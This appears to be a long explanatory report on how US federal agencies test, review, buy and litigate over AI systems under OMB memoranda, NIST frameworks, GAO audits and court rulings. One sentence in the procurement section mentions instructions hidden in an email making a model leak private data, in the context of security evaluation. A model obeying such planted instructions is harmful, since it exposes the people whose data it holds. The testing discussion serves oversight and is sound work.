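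A single pass mark would not suit every system in the government. A 5% false alarm rate might be excellent in a first screen for cancer but intolerable in a system that locks people out of a building during a fire. Vought wants the practices to be proportionate to the expected risk, and a fixed number would make that harder.

But OMB could have required each agency to set its own limits in writing before testing. M-25-21 doesn't require this, so an official who wants the tool can look at the results first and then decide that they are good enough. This omission seems more serious than the lack of a government-wide number, because setting limits in advance would take little work and would still let agencies adapt them to the use.

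### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

Much of this comes from M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which M-25-21 replaced. M-24-10 already required impact assessments, testing, independent review, monitoring, operator training and human oversight. Its instructions for testing a system without access to the code or data are almost word for word the same as those in M-25-21. The two memoranda differ mostly in what tests must establish and what agencies must do for the people affected.

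| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Conditions should mirror real use as closely as possible, and the agency should not use the AI unless results show benefits and sufficiently reduced risks | Testing must reflect expected real-world outcomes, with no particular result required |
| Benefits and risks | The agency should not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | The agency must document both |
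| Independent review | Covers the impact assessment and the test results | Covers the impact assessment |
| Review during use | At least yearly and after significant modifications, with new real-world tests | Periodic, where feasible |
| Differences between groups* | Test for significant disparities, reduce harmful ones, and stop if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | Describe data on protected groups, plan remedies for expected discrimination, and monitor for legal violations |
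| Public notice | Explain the system in plain language and tell people who interact with it | No such practice |
| Notice of adverse decisions* | Tell the person when AI use leads to one | No such practice |
| Human alternative* | Let people opt out of the AI where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Public input* | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
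| Appeals* | Human review and possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and appeal, when appropriate |
| Costs and signature | No separate requirement | Cost analysis and signed risk acceptance |

The asterisks mark duties that applied in 2024 only to AI affecting people's rights, and not to AI that affected safety alone.

The two new requirements in the last row are useful. The required signature makes it harder for anyone involved to claim afterwards that someone else made the decision. M-25-21 also requires agencies to compare the AI with their existing process and consider the effects of not using it, which matters if the examiners' old methods were slower and less fair than the new tool.

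Losing the disparity test could be serious for the fraud tool. Suppose a tenth of honest claimants belong to one ethnic group, and the tool wrongly flags 14% of them but 4% of other honest claimants. It still wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants overall, so the figures in the first table don't change, but honest people in the smaller group are three and a half times as likely to lose their payments temporarily. The 2024 rules would have required the agency to look for this disparity. M-25-21 still requires it to monitor, where feasible, for possible violations of civil rights law, and discrimination laws still apply. But the memorandum doesn't expressly require anyone to calculate error rates for each group.

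OMB's former notice rule covered adverse decisions such as the denial of benefits and "deeming a transaction fraudulent", though it allowed later notice in some cases, such as an active criminal investigation. Other laws may still require an agency to tell people that it has suspended their payments, but M-25-21 doesn't require it to tell them that AI was involved. People who don't know that AI was involved can hardly argue that the software made a mistake.

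The end of the opt-out, by contrast, does not affect this tool. OMB had already exempted AI used only to detect fraud, because fraudsters would opt out. It also accepted that agencies could not consult the targets of an investigation, but wanted them to consider asking outside experts or civil society groups about the technology.

Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told IAPP that the 2025 guidance was "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place". This fairly describes the internal process, in which an agency still tests, assesses, reviews and monitors. It is less accurate for claimants, who lost the notices and the explicit check for unequal error rates.

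The 2024 memorandum was not especially strict either. It set no numerical pass mark or minimum test size, and it let agencies use their own reviewers. Many of its requirements had qualifiers, and agencies could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. Its practices became mandatory on December 1, 2024, and OMB replaced them four months later, so there was little time to see how well they worked.

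M-24-10 was clearly stricter on one point. Unlike M-25-21, it let only the Chief AI Officer decide that a use on the presumed list fell outside the rules, and it required a documented risk assessment of that system first.

### What a fuller test plan would add

Agencies that want to do more can use the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI. The 2024 memorandum encouraged agencies to draw on the framework, but M-25-21 doesn't mention it.

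NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "Map" covers the system's purpose, its setting and the people it affects, "Measure" covers testing, and "Manage" covers what the organization does about the results. An organization should decide how much risk it will tolerate during mapping, before measurement. Under "Manage", it determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead, and it considers workable alternatives that don't use AI.

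NIST also publishes a playbook with suggested actions for each function. Applied to the fraud tool, the suggestions in NIST's *Measure* would add several things to the minimum that M-25-21 requires (the numbers here are invented):

- **Limits set in advance.** The agency might decide before the test that the tool must catch at least 85% of fraud and wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest claims.
- **Separate error rates.** It would report missed frauds and wrong flags separately, each with a confidence interval, instead of a single accuracy figure.
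- **Results by group.** It would break the error rates down by characteristics such as race, age, gender, ability and region.
- **Difficult conditions.** It would try the tool on incomplete forms, on a sudden surge of claims and on cases like those that caused trouble before. Testers would also submit claims designed to deceive it.
- **A separate test team.** People who did not build the system would test it, with enough independence and resources to report bad results.
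- **Known gaps.** The agency would record how the test differed from real use, and which risks it did not measure and why.
- **Alerts.** Staff would get a warning when results in use drifted away from the test results, and would know in advance what to do about it.

The first item is the most important thing missing from M-25-21. Even with an error limit of 5%, the agency would have to decide whether to apply it to the average or to every group. The tool in the earlier example would meet the limit on average but far exceed it for the group with a 14% error rate.

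NIST is also working on a more formal standard for AI testing. Its *Outline* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. If the contract for the fraud tool required at least 90% accuracy, the tool would pass verification. It could still fail validation if the agency needed to avoid suspending payments to tens of thousands of honest people.

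The outline also warns that many test results will be probabilistic and will go out of date as systems and their surroundings change. Knowledge is also often split between the developer, who understands the model but may not know how customers will use it, and the customer, who knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. This is another reason for an agency to run its own tests, even when the vendor's tests were good.

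In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. NIST is still revising the framework and will then update the playbook. It isn't clear how much of the advice on testing for bias will remain. NIST's *Metrology Center*, an online collection of metrics and testing tools, can help agencies choose a method, but NIST doesn't endorse or validate the methods listed there.

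At the end of July 2026, NIST had only an outline of its AI testing standard, though it had a public draft of the companion standard on AI documentation. NIST plans to pass its finished draft of the testing standard to private standards bodies, which may change it. The draft will be a general framework that doesn't focus on particular test methods, so an agency would still have to decide how many wrong flags are too many.

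## What do security, privacy and legal reviews check?

Agencies had to review their computer systems for security and privacy long before OMB wrote rules for AI, and those requirements still apply. An AI tool that screens benefit claims for fraud would have to pass these reviews as well as the ones in M-25-21.

| Review | What it asks | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Is the security risk acceptable? | A senior official called the authorizing official | Usually nothing |
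| FedRAMP | Does a cloud vendor protect federal data well enough? | The program or a sponsoring agency, and then each agency that uses the product | A listing in an online marketplace |
| Privacy threshold analysis | Does the system need a fuller privacy review? | The agency's privacy office | Usually nothing |
| Privacy impact assessment | How does the system handle personal information? | The chief information officer or an equivalent, usually with the privacy office | The assessment, unless it is too sensitive |
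| Privacy Act notice | What records does the agency keep on people, and who gets them? | The agency, usually through its senior privacy official | A notice in the *Federal Register* |

### Authorization to operate

Under Circular A-130, OMB's general policy on managing government information, an agency needs a senior official to accept the security risk of an information system before it runs the system. Agencies generally follow a process set out by NIST:

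1. The agency rates the harm that would follow if someone stole, altered or blocked the system's data, as low, moderate or high.
2. It selects security controls to match from NIST's catalog, Special Publication 800-53. They cover matters such as passwords, encryption and backups.
3. Staff or the vendor put the controls in place and describe them in a security plan.
4. An assessor checks whether the controls work and lists the weaknesses.
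5. The authorizing official reads the plan, the assessor's findings and the schedule for repairs, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
6. The agency keeps monitoring the controls, and the official can withdraw the authorization.

If the system handles personal information, the agency's senior privacy official must review these papers before the authorizing official decides.

For the fraud tool, an assessor might check whether an outsider can download the claims, or whether a clerk can secretly change a score. The assessor doesn't check whether the scores are right. One property that security staff protect is "integrity", which means that nobody has improperly altered the data. A tool that wrongly flags 49,500 honest claims can still have integrity, because those are the scores the model produced.

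Security still matters for safety, because an intruder who could change the training data could train the tool to ignore a fraud ring. But a conventional assessment may miss attacks that need no intrusion, such as when a claimant learns which phrases lower the score. In a footnote to M-25-21, Vought advised agencies to update their authorization and monitoring processes for AI "as necessary", but didn't explain how.

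According to another footnote, the acceptance of AI risk is "separate from" system authorization and does not supersede it. Authorization covers a whole information system, while M-25-21 applies only to the functions that rely on AI. If an agency adds automatic summaries to a claims system that it authorized years ago, security staff may have to reassess the change, but neither the old authorization nor a new one would show whether the summaries are correct.

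Many AI tools run on a vendor's computers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration, lets agencies share a security review of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. In the traditional process, an independent assessor tests the vendor's controls against a list drawn from the NIST catalog. Since 2025, the program has been replacing much of the paperwork with automated checks, under the name FedRAMP 20x.

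In the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, Congress told agencies to presume that a FedRAMP security assessment is adequate unless they have a demonstrable need for more. Each agency still issues its own authorization, because it decides who gets accounts and which data to upload. A FedRAMP listing is good evidence that a chatbot's vendor protects customer data, but not that the chatbot answers questions about veterans' benefits correctly. A program manager could easily mistake the listing for general government approval.

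### From a privacy form to a public notice

Privacy review often starts with a threshold analysis, a short questionnaire about what a system does and whose data it uses. The privacy office uses the answers to decide which further documents the system needs. If it finds that an existing assessment already covers the tool, the public may see nothing new. Such decisions can be contentious, as was the privacy paperwork for Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for immigration officers.

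GAO explains that the E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy technology that collects, maintains or disseminates information about identifiable people. Under OMB's 2003 instructions, agencies must describe what information they collect and why, who receives it, how they secure it and whether people can decline to provide it. The instructions don't require an assessment for systems that hold information only about government employees, so a tool that screens outside job applicants would need one, while a tool that scores current staff might not.

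Despite the similar name, this is a separate document from the AI impact assessment in M-25-21, which should refer to it where relevant.

The Privacy Act of 1974 also requires an agency to publish a notice if it keeps a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which it retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. The notice lists the kinds of people and data involved, explains how people can see and correct their records, and names the "routine uses" for which the agency may disclose those records. The agency must give the public 30 days to comment on a new routine use. The Act protects US citizens and permanent residents, so most foreign visitors have no rights under it.

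These reviews can catch problems that an accuracy test would miss. For example, if a border agency wanted to match travelers' faces against photographs from another program, a privacy officer should ask whether that program's privacy notice allows it. But an agency can describe its data correctly in every document and still buy a fraud tool that is wrong about most of the people it flags, so these reviews don't replace accuracy testing.

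Two provisions of the Privacy Act partly address accuracy. The first requires agencies to keep the records they use for decisions about people accurate enough to ensure fairness. A claimant could argue that a fraud score in the file is such a record, though the duty was written for facts such as income and address, and a score is a prediction. The second, added in 1988, covers computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to find people who aren't entitled to benefits. An agency generally can't suspend a payment because of a match until it has independently verified the information and given the person a chance to contest it. The hypothetical fraud tool suspends payments before anyone checks, but the matching rules probably wouldn't apply if it used only the agency's own records.

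### GAO's review of the privacy guidance

In March 2026, GAO reported on whether OMB tells agencies enough about privacy and AI. It had convened 12 experts for three days in January 2025, and they named ten risks and 13 challenges. GAO set aside three challenges that it couldn't reasonably expect OMB to address, such as gaps in the law. It then checked the other ten challenges against five OMB documents, including M-25-21 and Circular A-130.

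GAO found that OMB's guidance fully addressed two of the ten challenges, the shortage of skilled federal staff and the difficulty of applying privacy protections on a large scale, and partially addressed the other eight. Its ratings for those two were fairly generous, because it gave credit for passages in which OMB only encourages agencies to recruit talent or tells them to devote resources to privacy.

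One of the eight gaps directly affects testing. GAO found that OMB doesn't explain how to keep sensitive data from being exposed during evaluations, or how to weigh privacy against performance. For example, if an agency tests the fraud tool by sending old claims to the vendor, it discloses claimants' incomes and perhaps their illnesses. Removing those details protects the claimants but may make the test less realistic.

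GAO also found no instructions on how to cover AI in a privacy impact assessment. The experts said that agencies were unsure how much they had to involve the public, and might therefore do these assessments inconsistently or start using AI before dealing with the privacy problems. The experts also worried about routine uses. Agencies and OMB largely decide what qualifies, and a broadly worded use could let an agency use data in AI systems more extensively than anyone intended when the agency collected it.

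These ratings cover only OMB's documents, so an agency with a strong privacy office may have filled the gaps itself. GAO's older evidence suggests many had not. In 2022, privacy officials at 20 of the 24 large agencies told GAO they found it hard to apply privacy requirements to new technologies such as AI, and 13 of the 20 blamed a lack of guidance or expertise.

GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks, and that it issue guidance or help agencies share information on the eight challenges. OMB did not comment on the draft.

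### Does a lawyer have to approve the system?

Neither the seven minimum practices in M-25-21 nor the standard steps for security authorization and privacy impact assessments require a written legal opinion before an agency uses AI. M-25-21 directs Chief AI Officers to coordinate with other officials so that their agency's use of AI complies with the law. The independent reviewer of the AI impact assessment doesn't have to be a lawyer.

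Lawyers sit on the AI governance boards of the large agencies. But M-25-21 doesn't require a board to approve each use of AI, so its lawyers may never see a given use.

Lawyers usually get involved at particular points, such as when the agency signs a contract, agrees to share data or publishes a Privacy Act notice. They may ask whether a statute authorizes the program, whether the agency may use the data for it, and whether the law reserves the decision for a particular official. A civil rights office can ask who might be treated worse and whether disabled people can use the system. How thorough these reviews are depends on the agency and on what the program office tells the reviewers.

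Outsiders seldom learn what legal reviews conclude because agencies can normally withhold legal advice as privileged. An agency may have written a legal opinion even if it hasn't published one.

### How a court reaches an AI-assisted decision

M-25-21 gives the public no rights, according to a footnote in the memo, so people can't sue just because an agency skipped a required test. They can instead rely on three main kinds of law.

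The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency actions that are arbitrary, exceed the agency's authority or break required procedures. Judges look at whether the agency considered the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation. An agency that cut off benefits because of a score it couldn't explain would be vulnerable to a challenge, and a skipped test might help show that it hadn't considered errors. But courts can generally review only final actions under the Act. A temporary suspension may not qualify, and many benefit programs require people to finish the agency's own appeals before suing.

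The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Property can include benefits the person is already entitled to. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interests, including cost. Test results are evidence of the risk of error. If 85% of a tool's flags are wrong, the claimant has a strong argument for a hearing before the agency stops payments. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court held that Idaho had violated due process by relying on an unreliable formula to set care budgets for disabled people on Medicaid.

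The Constitution generally forbids only intentional discrimination, so showing that the fraud tool flags honest claimants in one ethnic group more often than in others isn't enough to prove a constitutional violation. Some statutes go further, such as those that let federal job applicants challenge a selection method that unjustifiably disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended it to.

In all three kinds of case, the person has usually been harmed already and has to discover that AI was involved.

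### The humanities grants

In May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled on a case involving the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholarship (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Even the head of the agency had not known that AI was used. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had chosen most of them as part of a campaign against spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

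The agency's staff had marked many grants as unrelated to DEI. Justin Fox of DOGE pasted short descriptions of those grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to digitize old books with movable flaps, because the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

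Fox put the answers into the spreadsheets that went to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman. McDonald objected that some of the reasons showed no connection with DEI, but DOGE rejected his advice and sent the termination letters in his name. He later testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was suitable for the job.

McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of the grants, according to a passage quoted in SDNY Blog's *“The Devil Made Me Do It” Defense Rejected*. The judge answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, attorney Jordan Ascher (2026) considers this the main lesson of the case. The court treated the classifications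 as the government's own because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers.

The terminations would have been unlawful even with a perfectly accurate DEI detector, because the Constitution didn't allow the government to end grants for that reason. The case therefore offers little guidance on how accurate a lawful system must be, and McMahon did not base the judgment on the Administrative Procedure Act's test for arbitrary decisions. But Ascher points out that the written exchange with ChatGPT made the government's motive unusually easy to prove.

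The case also shows how hard it can be to discover that an agency used AI. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record had to include everything the decision-makers had directly or indirectly considered. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed how Fox had used ChatGPT. If other courts follow this approach, agencies will have to hand over the prompts and outputs they relied on, but a plaintiff must first persuade a judge that the record is incomplete.

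The final ruling came 13 months after the terminations. By then, the planned grant periods of at least four of the seven individual plaintiffs had ended, although an injunction had paused the terminations in 2025. A federal appeals court is now considering the equal protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

### When AI helps to write the rules

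Agencies also use AI to write regulations, which can affect far more people than a batch of grants. Normally an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers the significant ones and explains its final choice. A language model could help at every stage. Drafting rules isn't on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but because a regulation has legal effects, the use would still count as high-impact if the model's output were a principal basis for what the rule requires. An agency can argue that it wasn't, because officials chose the policy and the model only supplied the wording.

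Ascher writes that DOGE and other agencies have sought to use language models to undo large numbers of regulations with very little human oversight. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reported that former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions associated with the technology. Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) described similar concerns that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend.

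It isn't obvious that a court should care who wrote the first draft, since officials have always signed text prepared by junior staff and contractors, and a judge can assess the published reasons whatever their origin. But the Supreme Court required "genuine justifications" in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a decision on which McMahon relied. Reasons are hardly the agency's genuine ones if a model invented them after officials had made up their minds, or if nobody at the agency checked them.

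Ascher thinks language models may be well suited to reviewing research, setting out competing views and finding weaknesses in a draft, as long as accountable officials can meaningfully check the work. That condition is sensible but hard to meet when a model summarizes 100,000 public comments. Officials could compare the summary with a random sample of the comments. If they read only the summary, they might never notice that it left out the one comment with a serious legal objection.

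Challengers may never get to make these arguments. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Ohio State University law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules and that AI-generated text can go undetected, so people who might sue don't know which rules to challenge. Courts also normally presume that officials did their work properly, and agencies often keep early drafts out of the record. The humanities plaintiffs overcame a similar obstacle because the record they received plainly didn't explain how anyone had chosen the grants. But a regulation comes with a long published explanation, which may look complete even if a model wrote most of it.

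## What can an agency find out about a commercial AI model it buys?

An agency that buys a commercial AI model can test it on its own cases, but otherwise depends on what the vendor publishes or the contract requires. Unlike an agency that builds its own AI, it usually can't inspect the training data, repeat old tests or decide when to change the model. The vendor controls the data and the model, and may replace the model months after the agency tested it.

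Agencies sometimes get AI they did not request. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) uses this purchase to illustrate how agencies get new features quickly when vendors take the lead. But without contract terms on AI, agencies run a greater risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability.

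### OMB's rules for buying AI

OMB issued its main instructions on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), on the same day as M-25-21. They apply to contracts that agencies put out to bid from September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that agencies extend after that date. If an agency signed a multiyear contract in early 2025, the memorandum won't apply until the agency extends that contract.

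Several provisions affect what an agency can learn about a product:

- Officials must identify foreseeable uses and, as far as practicable, judge early on whether any is likely to be high-impact. For those uses, GAO explains, agencies should tell vendors in the solicitation what documentation they must supply.
- Where practicable, agencies should seek detailed demonstrations and tests before they buy, in conditions close to those of real use, including the agency's own network.
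- An agency that runs an independent evaluation should choose the test data itself. The data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it.
- The components needed to operate and monitor the system should remain available for as long as the agency may need them.
- Contracts should permanently forbid the vendor to train commercial or public models on the agency's nonpublic data, or on the system's outputs, without the agency's explicit consent.

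The strictest of these terms protect the government's data and property rights. Vought mostly qualifies the testing terms with "should" or "where practicable". He also encourages agencies, "where appropriate", to prioritize getting documentation that helps them explain the system's outputs and track its performance. Agencies can use these provisions to demand a good deal of evidence, but an agency in a hurry can probably satisfy them with only a demonstration and a brochure.

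An agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract. A vendor competing for the contract has good reason to let officials test the product on, say, 500 difficult cases. Once the agency has moved its work onto the system, it can't easily leave a vendor that refuses such tests.

Contractors may also use AI without the agency's knowledge. A company hired to summarize public comments, for example, might use a language model because that is cheaper than paying people to read them. M-25-22 doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by choice, but it directs agencies to decide whether a contract should require the contractor to disclose such use.

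### What vendors must disclose about language models

A second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, applies to any large language model that an agency buys, whatever the agency uses it for. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, wrote it to carry out Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Trump set two principles in that order:

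- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

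Agencies must put compliance with these principles into new contracts, and they had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. In every solicitation for a language model, they must request at least four things from the vendor:

1. an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses
2. a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training process, known risks and benchmark scores
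3. tutorials or other guides for users
4. a way to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. Vought's list of extras includes the developer's instructions to the model that users don't see, the types of output that filters block, and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. It also includes the methods and results of the vendor's own tests for bias. One such test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask the model to assess the records of two politicians from different parties, then compare how often it refuses, how much it writes and how critical it is.

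These disclosures are useful beyond questions of ideology. A chatbot that invents eligibility rules fails at truth-seeking, and an agency may learn from a model card that a model often makes up citations. Vought lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly, to compare offers, if they mention this in the solicitation. He also recommends making the disclosure requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, which would help an agency end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

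Nearly all the evidence comes from the seller, which is a weakness. M-26-04 requires agencies to get enough information to determine whether a model complies, but not to test the model themselves. It also doesn't set a pass mark for either principle. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before they extend them.

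Vendor testing has some merit, since it would be wasteful for 40 agencies to repeat the same general bias test on the same model. But the vendor chooses the questions and decides how to score the answers. An agency could check a small sample itself, using questions its own staff and clients are likely to ask.

Agencies often have even less access when they buy through a reseller or get a model as part of a larger software package. Vought writes that the information available then depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate. He also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Few agencies could do much with the weights, and most would learn more from a list of known failures.

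M-26-04's only guidance on updates is that agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components to the model. If the contract doesn't require them, the agency may have information only about an earlier version of the model it is using.

OMB expected GSA to develop sample transparency terms and put them in a shared online repository, so each agency shouldn't have to draft its own from scratch. Under M-25-22, only executive branch agencies can use the repository, so outsiders can't use it to see what the government asks for. GSA has also written contract language for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots. According to GAO, the language states who owns the data and limits how vendors can use records of the chats.

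### What GAO learned from 13 purchases

For its April 2026 report, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. Its auditors analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible, as well as officials at the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST. GAO chose the acquisitions for variety, so its findings don't show how common a problem is across the government.

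Officials at all five agencies said they had trouble getting access to technical experts. Veterans Affairs staff who were buying a system to help assess benefit claims knew too little about the technology to set effective criteria for choosing between vendors. This lack of knowledge affects testing too, because people who can't tell which proposal is better are unlikely to know which error rates to ask about. Officials buying a tool to detect network intrusions said a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed their work.

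All five agencies also struggled to choose methods for testing AI before and after purchase. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one. Its terms didn't let FEMA require the vendor to keep testing the tool after the award.

Maven, a military program that uses AI to find possible targets in satellite and aerial images, had a similar problem. Its early contracts lacked clear requirements, so officials couldn't hold vendors accountable. Officials later added performance measures and tested several vendors' products under small contracts before making larger commitments. Other agencies could do the same for ordinary office software, though paying for several trials makes sense only if the eventual purchase is large.

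GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined required staff to record lessons from buying AI. Two cases show what they lost:

- Veterans Affairs tried a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. It abandoned the tool in January 2023 because the improvement over existing methods didn't justify the extra cost. Staff wrote down no lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.
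- FEMA staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had difficulty telling types of dwellings apart. They also expected errors in regions that looked different from those in the training images. They told the vendor but didn't document any of this, and FEMA renewed its use of the vendor for another 12 months. Homeland Security officials told GAO in February 2026 that FEMA no longer used the system.

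GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require officials to systematically collect lessons, including good contract clauses, and submit them to GSA's repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. The recommendations would help later buyers learn from earlier tests, though they wouldn't require more testing. Sharing those lessons could have helped other FEMA staff using the same damage model.

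These findings show that M-25-22 will be hard to follow, because it relies on teams of experts that several of these programs didn't have. They don't show whether the memorandum works, because all 44 contracts and agreements predate it and GAO looked at the policies in force in September 2025, three months before agencies' deadline for updating them.

### Testing a model and testing a use

A model test measures what a model can do in general, such as how many medical exam questions it answers correctly. A use test checks whether a particular tool does a particular job well enough with the agency's own records, instructions and staff. The two OMB memoranda on buying AI reflect this distinction by excluding work on general testing methods for the public or the whole government, but not tests for "a particular agency application".

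NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Even if they did, an agency would need to test a model for its own use, because a model that answers medical questions well may miss an allergy on page 60 of a scanned file.

An updated model can score higher on a benchmark but do worse at the buyer's own task. Suppose a hospital uses a commercial model to summarize patient records, and the vendor releases a new version with a higher benchmark score. The hospital runs both versions on the same 1,000 records. The old version leaves out a drug allergy in 20 summaries, and the new one does so in 30.

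| | New version includes the allergy | New version omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version includes the allergy | 962 | 18 | 980 |
| Old version omits it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The new version alone failed on 18 records, and the old version alone failed on eight. The 12 records on which both failed don't help the hospital choose between the versions. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. So the hospital has reason to suspect the new version is worse for its purpose, and it should test more records before switching. It can do that only if the vendor keeps the old version available in the meantime.

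GSA runs a fixed set of performance tests on leading models for USAi and repeats them over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. The results can save other agencies work by showing them which models to try first, but they can't replace the hospital's test because GSA doesn't have the hospital's records.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also works mainly on models and general methods. GAO writes that the center supports testing and joint research on commercial AI, and intends to conduct security evaluations with agencies and companies. It also plans to develop methods others can use for their own evaluations. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't provide for public transparency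 about the testing and didn't include every leading developer. An agency may therefore not find a federal report on the model it wants to buy.

Where such a report exists, it may cover only part of what the agency needs to know. For example, a security evaluation could show whether instructions hidden in an email can make a model leak private data, which matters to an office whose chatbot reads emails from the public. But neither that evaluation nor a FedRAMP listing would show whether the chatbot gives the right deadline for an appeal.

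### The voluntary tests of frontier models

The government's newest testing program is narrower still. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and measures how well they can hack. Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The program has two parts:

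- A classified benchmarking process assesses models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that specializes in intercepting communications and protecting government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director at the White House.
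- Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and they work with the government to choose those partners. The aim is to let the operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses early.

Neither outcome is an endorsement of the model. A model is covered if it could be unusually useful to hackers, and a model that falls below the threshold may also perform poorly on other tasks.

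The agencies that buy these models may not see the results. The order provides for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" but doesn't mention procurement staff. NIST, whose work is closest to ordinary product testing, has only a consulting role in the program's design, through the Secretary of Commerce.

A White House official announced on August 3, 2026, that the framework for voluntary AI safety tests was complete. The official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

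The government has not published a list of participants. Rozen reported that the White House had invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests, and cited another outlet's report that OpenAI and Google were invited too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, also sent staff to meetings on the framework. Attending a meeting doesn't commit a company to hand over its models. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

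The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary program could have gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

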